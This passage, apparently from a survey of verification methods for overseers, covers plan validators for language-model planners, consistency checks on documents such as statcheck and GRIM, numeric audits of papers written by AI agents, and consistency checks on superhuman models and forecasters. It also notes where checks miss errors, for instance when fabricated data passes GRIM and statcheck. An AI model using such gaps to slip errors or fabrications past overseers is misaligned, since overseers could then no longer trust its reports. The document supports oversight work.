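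Other researchers tested similar combinations on more varied tasks. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) used LLM-Modulo for scheduling. The critics for trips checked that each stay had the right length, the flights existed and the traveller was in the right city for every event. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) paired validators with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM-Modulo with other travel planners. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked plans for simulated household robots. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checked the steps of customer-service and travel-booking agents as they worked.

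| Study | Task | Model | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundawar and colleagues | Finding meeting times | GPT-4o | 56% | 83% |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Blocksworld, long plans | o1-preview | 24% | 98% |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | o1-preview | 13% | 44% |
| Lu and colleagues | Travel plans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 58% |
| Wang and colleagues | Several household tasks at once | Qwen3-8B | 20% | 93% |
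| Bhat and colleagues | Telecom support | GPT-5.4 Mini | 72% | 95% |
| Bhat and colleagues | Travel bookings | GPT-5.4 | 55% | 58% |

In the first four rows, the model had one attempt without checks and up to ten with them, so part of the improvement comes from the extra attempts. Extra attempts only help, though, if something can recognise a valid plan. The last column also understates how useful a validator is to an overseer. A sound validator accepts no faulty plans, so the remaining 2% to 56% of tasks in those rows end without an accepted plan. Without a validator, the overseer receives faulty plans mixed in with the good ones.

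Checking the travel plans one requirement at a time can be misleading. Without checks, DeepSeek-V3 satisfied 81% of the individual common-sense constraints, but only 26% of its plans satisfied all of them. Only 7% also met all the user's own requirements, such as the total budget.

In the robot study, the checker also repaired some plans itself. If a robot tries to grasp a cup that is too far away, the failed precondition determines the missing step, which is to move closer. Wang and colleagues' system inserts such steps and returns only the less obvious problems to the language model. It also validates the combined plan, because subplans that work separately can conflict when they involve the same objects.

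The telecom result depended heavily on rules that weren't in the written policy. With checks derived from the policy alone, the success rate of another model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 32% to 42%. It reached 71% after the researchers studied some of the agent's runs and added the missing rules they found. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of "at most 2GB" where the task required exactly 2GB. The success rate reached 88% when a small language model also listed the actions that each request called for. Some of these extra checks describe what the benchmark expects, so a company using checks based on its own rulebook would probably see a gain closer to the 10 points from the policy alone.

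A model that already succeeds almost every time has little to gain from such help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gave models a full set of planning tools on PlanBench, an older benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the tools, while GPT-5 mini rose from 77% to 92% with them. The stronger GPT-5.4 also improved greatly with the tools, reaching 100% on three of the four sets of tasks.

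Having a model review its own actions does not replace a validator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o, as agents that acted one step at a time, and ended an episode when the agent tried an impossible action. On solvable tasks, 67% of episodes ended this way. When the same model reviewed every action first, 66% did, and more episodes ran out of time.

The models in that study also recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 episodes. A validator will reject every plan for an impossible task, but those rejections don't show whether the task is impossible or the model has failed to find a valid plan. Showing that no plan exists takes a different tool, such as a planner that searches every reachable state.

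### When the model of the actions is wrong

If the description of the starting state, actions and goal is complete and accurate, a validator misses no errors and raises no false alarms. But someone has to write that description, or model, and Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* that "a plan is only as valid as that model".

Suppose the repair crew cuts its generator task to 20 litres. The three tasks now need 95 litres, so the plan passes. If each machine burns another 2 litres while warming up, but this effect isn't listed, the plan still passes even though the crew needs 101 litres and the generator will stop early. Similarly, if the description of the drive to London omits that the truck leaves Paris, the validator will treat the truck as being in both cities and let it load a parcel in either.

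*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses task descriptions that read well but leave out a fact needed to reach the goal. The planner then finds no plan, and its error messages help to locate the missing fact. Omissions of this kind therefore tend to cause false alarms, which people investigate. If the description instead leaves out a cost or a harmful side effect, the check misses the problem, which may stay hidden until someone carries out the plan.

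Sometimes the simplification is deliberate. Shrestha and colleagues' system plans which online tools to call before it knows what they will return, so it records that coordinates are available but not which city they are for. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice, a plan that looks up only Paris is therefore valid, and a language model has to add the lookup for Nice during execution. The validator can confirm that the extra step does no harm, but not that it is needed, so it would also accept a redundant second lookup for Paris.

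The starting state can also be wrong. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) warns that the specification for an emergency response may give the wrong number of responders or omit constraints that people take for granted. Checks during execution can catch some of these mistakes. The repair crew expects 60 litres in the tank after the first task, but the gauge shows 58, so they can revise the plan while they still have fuel. Automatic safeguards also need an accurate model. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a filter on a machine's actions blocks only the violations its model can predict.

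### Business, research and policy plans

Business plans rarely come with a PDDL file, but many contain budgets, dates and staff lists that a machine can check. A person or a language model first has to extract these from the text, and extraction errors can cause misses and false alarms, as they did with the dialogue constraints.

A budget works like the fuel tank. Suppose a company starts the year with €50,000, pays €40,000 in January and €30,000 in February, and receives €60,000 in March. It ends the quarter with €40,000, but in February it is €20,000 short. A check on the quarterly total would therefore pass a plan that a check on the running balance would reject.

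Steps in a plan can depend on each other in a circle. In a research plan, the ethics committee may need to see the final questionnaire before giving approval, the questionnaire may depend on a pilot study, and the pilot may need the committee's approval. A project can meet any two of these conditions, but if all three apply, it can never start. A machine can find such a circle the same way it finds one in a set of price comparisons, and *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a system that rejects any AI agent's plan containing one.

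Once the dependencies are known, a machine can check the dates. Tasks of six, five and four weeks fit into a twelve-week project if they run at the same time, but they take fifteen weeks if each has to wait for the one before. The same check can catch a policy plan that requires firms to hold a licence from July when the office that issues licences opens in September. To check staffing, the machine adds up the hours assigned to each person each week across all projects and compares the total with the hours that person works.

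No such procedure can establish whether the strategy is wise. A machine can confirm that a plan to open ten shops stays within budget if sales match the forecast, but not that customers will come, or that the money wouldn't be better spent elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that people cannot feasibly write sound verifiers for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, and that this makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic, since nothing exposes its errors. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their critics to the reviewers of NASA missions, who at best certify "no objection" from their own point of view, and a passed budget check likewise means only that there is no objection to the plan's budget.

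Mechanical checks can still narrow what people have to judge. A machine can rerun the budget with lower and lower sales until the balance falls below zero. If that happens at 5% below the forecast, the reviewers know the plan depends on an unusually accurate forecast, and they can ask for the evidence behind it.

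## Documents: facts that must agree across the text

Most documents state or imply some facts more than once, so an overseer can have a machine compare the copies, even though a report can't be run like a program or stepped through like a plan. Suppose an annual report lists sales of €2.1 million in the north, €3.4 million in the south and €1.8 million abroad, followed by a total of €7.3 million. The total is redundant because readers can work it out from the three items. If someone mistypes the figure for the south as €4.3 million, the items add up to €8.2 million and no longer match the total. Without the total, nothing in the report would contradict the wrong figure.

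A mismatch proves that at least one copy is wrong, but not which one. The comparison misses an error that appears in every copy, so it is most useful when the copies have separate origins. If a model mistakenly writes €4.3 million in the table and then calculates the total from the table, it gets €8.2 million and the figures agree.

| Facts that must agree | A violation | What can still be wrong |
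|---|---|---|
| Total and items | The items add up to 7.3 but the total is 7.5 | An item is missing from both |
| Units | A table in thousands of euros has 450, and the text has €450 | Table and text share the wrong unit |
| Date and weekday | "Tuesday 12 March 2026", which is a Thursday | Date and weekday both belong to the wrong day |
| Defined terms | A contract uses "Completion Date" but never defines it | The definition is not what the parties agreed |
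| Cross-references | "See clause 14" in a contract with 12 clauses | The clause exists but covers something else |
| Cited works | No catalogue lists the cited article | The article exists but doesn't support the claim |

Stating the weekday alongside a date lets a checker catch about six in seven random errors in the date, since a random wrong date has a one in seven chance of falling on that weekday. Cross-references are harder to check. If a lawyer inserts a new clause 5, the old clause 9 becomes clause 10, and every typed reference to clause 9 now points to the wrong clause. A program that only tests whether clause 9 exists will miss these errors.

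These checks can also raise false alarms. Three equal shares, each rounded to 33%, add up to 99%, and the shares in a survey that lets people tick several answers can correctly add up to 150%. An article missing from every catalogue may be real but obscure.

### Double-entry bookkeeping

Accountants create redundancy on purpose by entering every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. A company that pays €500 in cash for a printer debits its equipment account and credits its cash account by €500. Total debits must therefore equal total credits across all the accounts, whatever the company has bought or sold. If a clerk types the debit as €50, the totals differ by €450. Swapping two digits or shifting a number by a decimal place always produces a difference divisible by nine, as here, so bookkeepers use divisibility by nine as a clue to the kind of mistake.

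The totals still agree if the clerk forgets the purchase, enters it twice, swaps the debit and the credit, or books the printer as a travel expense. They also agree if the clerk misreads the invoice and enters €800 on both sides, or if two mistakes cancel out. The totals will also match if a fraudster invents a purchase and enters both halves.

Both entries usually come from one person reading one invoice, so they share that person's mistakes. The bank records the same payment separately. Comparing the cash account with the bank statement therefore reveals the forgotten payment, the duplicate and the €800 entry, but not the printer recorded as a travel expense.

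### A missing zero

In late 2024, news media around the world warned about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The paper behind the warnings estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one retardant from such utensils. To calculate the safety limit for a 60-kilogram adult, the researchers multiplied 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight by 60. The answer is 420,000, but they wrote 42,000. This made the estimated intake appear to be 83% of the limit, when it was about 8%.

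*AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), a news item from the association Universities South Africa (USAf), reports that researchers quickly showed that an AI model could have found the error in seconds. (The item says the intake seemed to exceed the limit, but by the paper's figures it was just below.) A calculator would have been enough, because the paper gave both factors and the product. A reader could also have caught the error without one, since the limit of 7,000 per kilogram comes to 70,000 for only ten kilograms, already more than the 42,000 given for sixty.

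Casting out nines would have missed the error, because 420,000 and 42,000 both reduce to 6. The researchers later corrected the figure and said their overall conclusion still held. Their finding that flame retardants from recycled electronics end up in household products didn't depend on the multiplication.

### Statcheck: recomputing p-values

Psychologists usually report a statistical test with three numbers. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from what researchers would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom depend mainly on sample size. The *p*-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect, and by convention a result counts as significant if *p* is below .05. The first two numbers determine the third. For a *t*-test, *p* = 2 × P(*T* ≥ |*t*|), where *T* follows the *t* distribution with the given degrees of freedom.

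Statcheck is a free program that searches articles for such results, recomputes each *p*-value and compares it with the published one. Suppose an article contains "*F*(1, 23) = 4.5, *p* = .23", where *F* is another test statistic and the numbers in brackets are its degrees of freedom. Statcheck recomputes *p* as .045 and marks the result as a gross inconsistency, because the recomputed value is significant but the published one is not.

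The program has to allow for rounding. A paper might report a *t* of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and "*p* < .05". A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055, but the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives *p*-values from .0613 down to .0498. Because part of that range is below .05, statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It found results it could read in 16,695 of them, with about 258,000 *p*-values. Half of these articles contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* gives the corresponding shares of *p*-values as 9.7% and 1.4%. Gross inconsistencies were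 more common among results presented as significant, which could mean that researchers check unwelcome results more carefully, or that some researchers round in their own favour.

### Critics of statcheck

Statcheck assumes that published *p*-values are uncorrected, but some tests require a correction. For example, when researchers measure the same people several times, they may have to multiply the degrees of freedom by a factor between 0 and 1, which raises *p*. They usually still publish the original degrees of freedom, so the published numbers don't match even when they are correct. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) describes an automatic statcheck report on one of his own papers, which appeared on a public website. The report flagged 18 results, of which four were mistakes and 14 were false alarms, mostly because of such corrections.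 In one false alarm, the paper gave *p* = .053 and statcheck calculated .038. Schmidt adds that statcheck does not flag a paper that wrongly omits the correction.

Statcheck's developers replied in 2017 with *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*. They found that corrections were more common in psychology than they had first estimated, but did not explain the high error rates. They estimated that statcheck catches between 85.3% and 100% of real inconsistencies, depending on settings and assumptions. Schmidt calculated only 52% from their data.

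Schmidt and statcheck's developers probably divided by different totals. In Schmidt's count of 1,120 tests, statcheck caught 29 real inconsistencies, raised 19 false alarms, missed an estimated 27 inconsistencies, and failed to recognise 435 tests at all. If it missed only five inconsistencies among the tests it did read, it caught 29 of 34, which matches the developers' 85.3%. The other 22 would be Schmidt's estimate for the tests it never read. The developers' figure is useful for judging whether the recomputation works, but an overseer who wants to know how many errors remain in a paper should use Schmidt's.

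Statcheck reads only results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings and found that small deviations from this format, such as the semicolon in "*t*(12)=1.2; *p*=.34", were enough to make it skip a result. Statcheck leaves skipped results out of its output, so an empty list of errors may mean that it detected no results to check. It also misread many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square, a different test, and calculated meaningless *p*-values for them.

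Even so, statcheck may be useful before publication, when authors can check each alarm and correct real mistakes. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted statcheck and two similar journals that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other changes at those two journals could account for part of the difference.

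### GRIM: means that no answers can produce

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported mean is possible, using only the mean and the number of people. Suppose 20 people rate something in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a paper gives their average as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A sum of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers averages 3.47.

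If a mean *M* is reported to two decimals for a sample of *N* people, the sum must be at least (*M* − 0.005)*N* and less than (*M* + 0.005)*N*. In the example, that range is 69.3 to 69.5. If the range contains no whole number, the mean is impossible. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so the test catches about four in five means with random wrong decimals. With 50 people it catches half, and with 100 or more it catches essentially none, because the range then always contains a whole number.

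Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced GRIM in a 2017 paper. Of the 71 psychology articles they could test, about half contained at least one impossible mean, and more than a fifth contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Like the errors statcheck finds, these are mostly reporting errors, and they don't show how many conclusions were wrong.

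GRIM gives false alarms when the checker makes wrong assumptions about the data, and *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) sets out these assumptions. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the mean of 3.47 becomes possible, because 66/19 = 3.474. It is also possible if each person gave three ratings and the researchers averaged all 60, because 208/60 = 3.467. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic treated each score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The researchers answered that each score combined two or three ratings, and the larger denominators made some of those means possible. Ages can also cause false alarms, because some researchers record them in whole years and others in decimals.

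### Numbers in papers by AI agents

Someone who invents the data can easily pass both GRIM and statcheck by choosing a possible mean and calculating the *p*-value correctly. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-fabricated tables, notes that neither test was designed for papers that a language model can generate in full, including the tables. When an AI agent has written the paper, though, an overseer often has the agent's files too and can compare them with the text.

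Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple check for whether the number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. A stricter program that also compared the words around each number certified 85 claims, and human readers agreed with it on 78 of them. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified claim needs a closer look and may well be correct.

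The comparison is easier when the agent states how it got each number. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), the writing agent attaches a few lines of code to every number it adds. The code must calculate the value from the raw data, and a program reruns it and compares the result with the text. On a random sample of 300 numbers from AI-revised papers, this caught 12 of the 13 errors that two model audits agreed on and flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers. Searching the files for a matching value caught one error and flagged 22 correct numbers, because the agents had calculated many new results that the files didn't contain. In one typical error, the agent counted 48 extra successes out of 200 and reported a gain of "48 points" instead of 24 percentage points.

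Recalculating a number may not catch a mistake about what should be counted. In one paper, the text gave 14 data series and the attached code also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so the correct number was 12. The same agent wrote both the sentence and the code, so both contained its mistake.

Whether the check ran automatically also mattered. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them. About three errors per paper remained whether the agent had no check or had one it could choose to call. None remained when the check ran after every edit and returned the correct value. Model reviewers were a poor substitute for the check. When papers contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

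### When a model has to read the text

Adding up the items in a total is mechanical, but finding them in prose usually requires interpretation. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, has 23 checks, including whether percentages add up to 100, whether the sample size stays the same across sections, and whether the text agrees with the tables. Only three are fixed text checks, and a language model carries out most of the others. Once a model decides which numbers belong together, or whether two sentences conflict, an alarm no longer proves that there is an error, because the model may misread the text or give a different verdict the next time. Investigating alarms then becomes the largest of the three kinds of work that a check takes.

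In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, then ran a second pass to remove false alarms. People reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 planted errors, but only 54% of the faulty cross-references. Newer models would probably do better on both measures.

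GPT-5 found one real mistake that could not have been caught by comparing statements within the document. A paper described a dataset of 30 million pairs and said that the researchers had used the first 15 million. Those figures are consistent with each other, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs, a fact GPT-5 had apparently learned in training.

Missing information is even harder to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through current models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Deleting a fact creates no contradiction unless the fact also appears elsewhere in the paper, just as an unrecorded purchase leaves the books balanced. Litvak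 did not count false alarms, and combining the systems' findings also combines their false alarms.

### Repairing an inconsistent set of claims

An overseer who knows that a report contradicts itself still has to find the claims responsible. In January 2026, He and colleagues proposed a method for this called QXR. It repeatedly prompts the model to judge whether a particular group of claims can all be true together, rather than having it sort out the whole set at once.

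Suppose a report has 32 claims, and three price comparisons among them form a cycle. QXR splits the claims into two halves of 16. If the model judges one half inconsistent, the search continues there. If each half is consistent but the whole is not, the conflict needs claims from both halves. QXR then keeps one half fixed and removes claims from the other until removing any more would make the conflict disappear. It then shrinks the fixed half in the same way, which leaves the three price claims. If the model's verdicts are right, the number of questions put to the model grows in proportion to *k* log *N*, where *k* is the number of claims in the conflict and *N* is the number in the set. QXR deletes at least one claim from each conflict it finds, preferring claims that belong to several conflicts, and repeats the search until the model finds no more.

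With QXR, Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the valid claims in the dataset with small factual edits, up from 57%. In the other fact-checking dataset, the share it kept fell from 98% to 96%. On sets of conflicting search results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 85% of valid claims with QXR, up from 81%, but the share of kept claims that were valid fell from 96% to 89%. The method therefore helps most when a model notices contradictions but discards too many valid claims, and it may not justify the extra questions otherwise.

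He and colleagues warn that consistency "should not be equated with truth". Suppose one page of a report gives the correct date of an accident and two others repeat the same wrong date. Each wrong copy conflicts with the correct one, so deleting the correct date is the smallest repair. The scoring didn't penalise this, because it accepted any repair that removed as few claims as possible. An overseer who wants the truth therefore has to check the sources for each conflict. Deleting claims automatically would also hide real disagreements between sources that a reader should know about.

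### Contradictions in a model specification

The rules that developers write for AI models can contradict each other too. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document on how the company's models should behave. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues searched it for rules that no response could satisfy together (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, October 2026). Under one rule, the model should carry out certain text conversions without comment when a program will process the result, but under another it should point out false premises. If a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", the model has to break one of these rules.

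Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English and used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Translating the rules into formal logic would have allowed a mechanical check, but it would have lost distinctions between words like "must", "should" and "may". They divided the document into 405 rules, each with its conditions and any relevant exceptions and examples. Most of the more than 80,000 possible pairs consist of unrelated rules, so the researchers grouped related rules into 32 sets. They compared only rules with equal authority, because the document already specifies which level of authority takes precedence. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and no response satisfies both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict.

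Two reviewers then examined every report. The table compares this structured method with simpler ones, each of which also ran five times with Opus 5:

| Method | Reports | Held up | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | – |
| Whole document, with a coding agent | 9 | 0 | – |
| Section by section, with the required arguments | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Related rules in groups, plain detection | 221 | 3 | $15.82 |
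| Related rules in groups, with the required arguments | 13 | 5 | $11.12 |

Most false reports from plain detection came from overlooking an exception, a worked example or a response that would satisfy both rules. The dollar figures cover only the model's work. Reviewers read about 74 reports for each valid one with plain detection, compared with fewer than three with the structured method, so the saving in people's time is much larger than the saving in computing. The difference between five findings and three is too small to show that the structured method misses fewer contradictions, and nobody knows how many the document contains.

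The confirmed findings are open to argument. In one, a parent describes having put a child at risk and asks the model to say "I'm not a bad mom". Xie and colleagues see a conflict between a rule that the model "may" follow norms of politeness and a rule that it should not flatter users. But "may" only permits politeness, so a reply without flattery breaks neither rule. In another, a rule against making changes to text that the user didn't request conflicts with a rule that code should "typically" run without errors, though "typically" arguably leaves room for an exception. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally. Even if some are not strict contradictions, each identifies a passage where the company could state more clearly what it wants.

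## Forecasts and judgments: answers that must fit together

When two statements in a report contradict each other, an overseer can often find out which is wrong by checking the sources, but there is no such source for a forecast about 2040. An AI system's answers are also hard to check when it is better at the task than any person. For example, anyone can see that a chess program wins its games, but even a grandmaster may be unable to tell whether its assessment of a particular position is right.

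In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out that people can still notice contradictions in such cases. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team must survive the group stage to win, so at least one of these forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

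This kind of consistency check starts with a relation between questions that forces a relation between their correct answers. For example, if event A requires event B, A cannot be more likely than B. The overseer asks the model for each probability separately and tests whether the answers obey this rule. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and here it is applied to a model instead of a program. The overseer only has to understand how the questions are connected.

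### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tried this on systems available in 2023. One was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win), assuming both sides play as well as possible. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move should therefore leave the rating unchanged. Rotating or reflecting the board should also leave it unchanged if there are no pawns or castling. A player's prospects should stay the same after they make their only legal move or the move Leela recommends.

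| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Small differences after a recommended move can be legitimate, because the outcome becomes slightly more certain as the game goes on. Large differences are errors, and they occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

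Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Random sampling therefore finds fewer errors as a system improves. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that have produced the largest disagreements so far. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

For forecasting, the researchers wrote 380 sets of related questions about the future and put them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They scored each set from 0 (consistent) to 1, and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations:

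| Rule | Sets | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

If P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A), because both products are the probability that A and B both happen. Fluri and colleagues take GPT-4's poor result here as a sign that complicated rules may keep exposing errors as models improve. But the poor result is partly due to the scoring. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the two probabilities must miss a sum of 1 by 0.2 to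 count as one.

Randomness accounts for little of the inconsistency. When the researchers asked the same question four times without rewording it, they saw less than a fifth as many strong violations. Instructing GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together reduced its strong violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the rule on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

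In the first of two legal tests, a small language model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In the second test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. The researchers made each record better or worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

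The bail rule rests on a view about justice rather than on logic, but almost everyone agrees that further crimes should never help a suspect, including people who disagree about who deserves bail. Other rules can raise false alarms. A reworded question may describe a slightly different event, so the researchers checked the rewordings by hand. A published forecast can also influence what it predicts. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas a forecast of 5% may reassure them, so either forecast could be right if published, even though the two disagree.

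### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

Forecasts of 50% and 51% for an event and its opposite are inconsistent, but much less so than 90% and 90%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the degree of inconsistency by calculating how much money a trader could make by betting against the model.

In their example, a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Each probability serves as the price of a bet that pays $1 if that party wins, so the trader can sell the model one bet on each party for a total of $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and knows before the election that the profit will be at least 20 cents.

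A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a trader a profit whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that no Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them. So if the trader's best guaranteed profit is zero, no further test of the same forecasts can reveal an inconsistency.

With bets of a fixed size, forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite count as no more or less inconsistent than forecasts of 89% and 1%, because both pairs miss a total of 100% by ten points. The second pair is arguably worse, since a forecast of 89% implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the 1% forecast. Paleka and colleagues therefore use a market in which a trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* receives ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't.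 If the amount is negative, the trader pays.

Suppose the model's forecasts are 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. The trader moves them to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader receives ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4), or about 0.01. If it doesn't, the trader receives ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6), which is also about 0.01. In general, for forecasts *p* and *q*, the largest guaranteed profit is

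−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This gives 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers use that value as the threshold for failing a check. For forecasts of 89% and 1%, it gives 0.057, nearly six times as much. The same method works for every rule, so an overseer can add up violations of different rules in one unit.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Researchers often test forecasters on past questions, but a model may already have seen the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) identifies many forms of such leakage. Consistency checks avoid the problem because they need no outcomes, but they are evidence of forecasting skill only if consistent models also tend to be accurate.

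Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and concerned events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They then calculated the correlation between the Brier scores and the trader's profit. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and inaccuracy rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

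| Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some rules are therefore good guides to accuracy and others are useless. On news questions, forecasters that broke the simplest rule, about opposites, more often even tended to be more accurate. Generally better models tend to do better on both measures. Error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, slightly below the figures for all ten rules. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from a small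 group of forecasters, and the researchers excluded those that did worse than guessing.

They also tested whether making a forecaster consistent makes it more accurate. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its forecasts with the consistent prices that the trader would set. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably on other rules, and accuracy did not reliably improve either. If a model's two answers imply probabilities of 50% and 40% for the same event, settling on about 45% removes the disagreement, but the correct probability may be far from both figures.

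Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on forecasts of stock returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They then used a standard optimisation program to search for the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers, rather than testing one rule at a time.

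In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small loss in a stock, 0.3833 to a small gain, and 0.8167 to either one. The first two add up to 0.7833. A trader with a dollar to stake can buy a third of a bet on each of the first two events and sell a third of a bet on the combined event. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the trader keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

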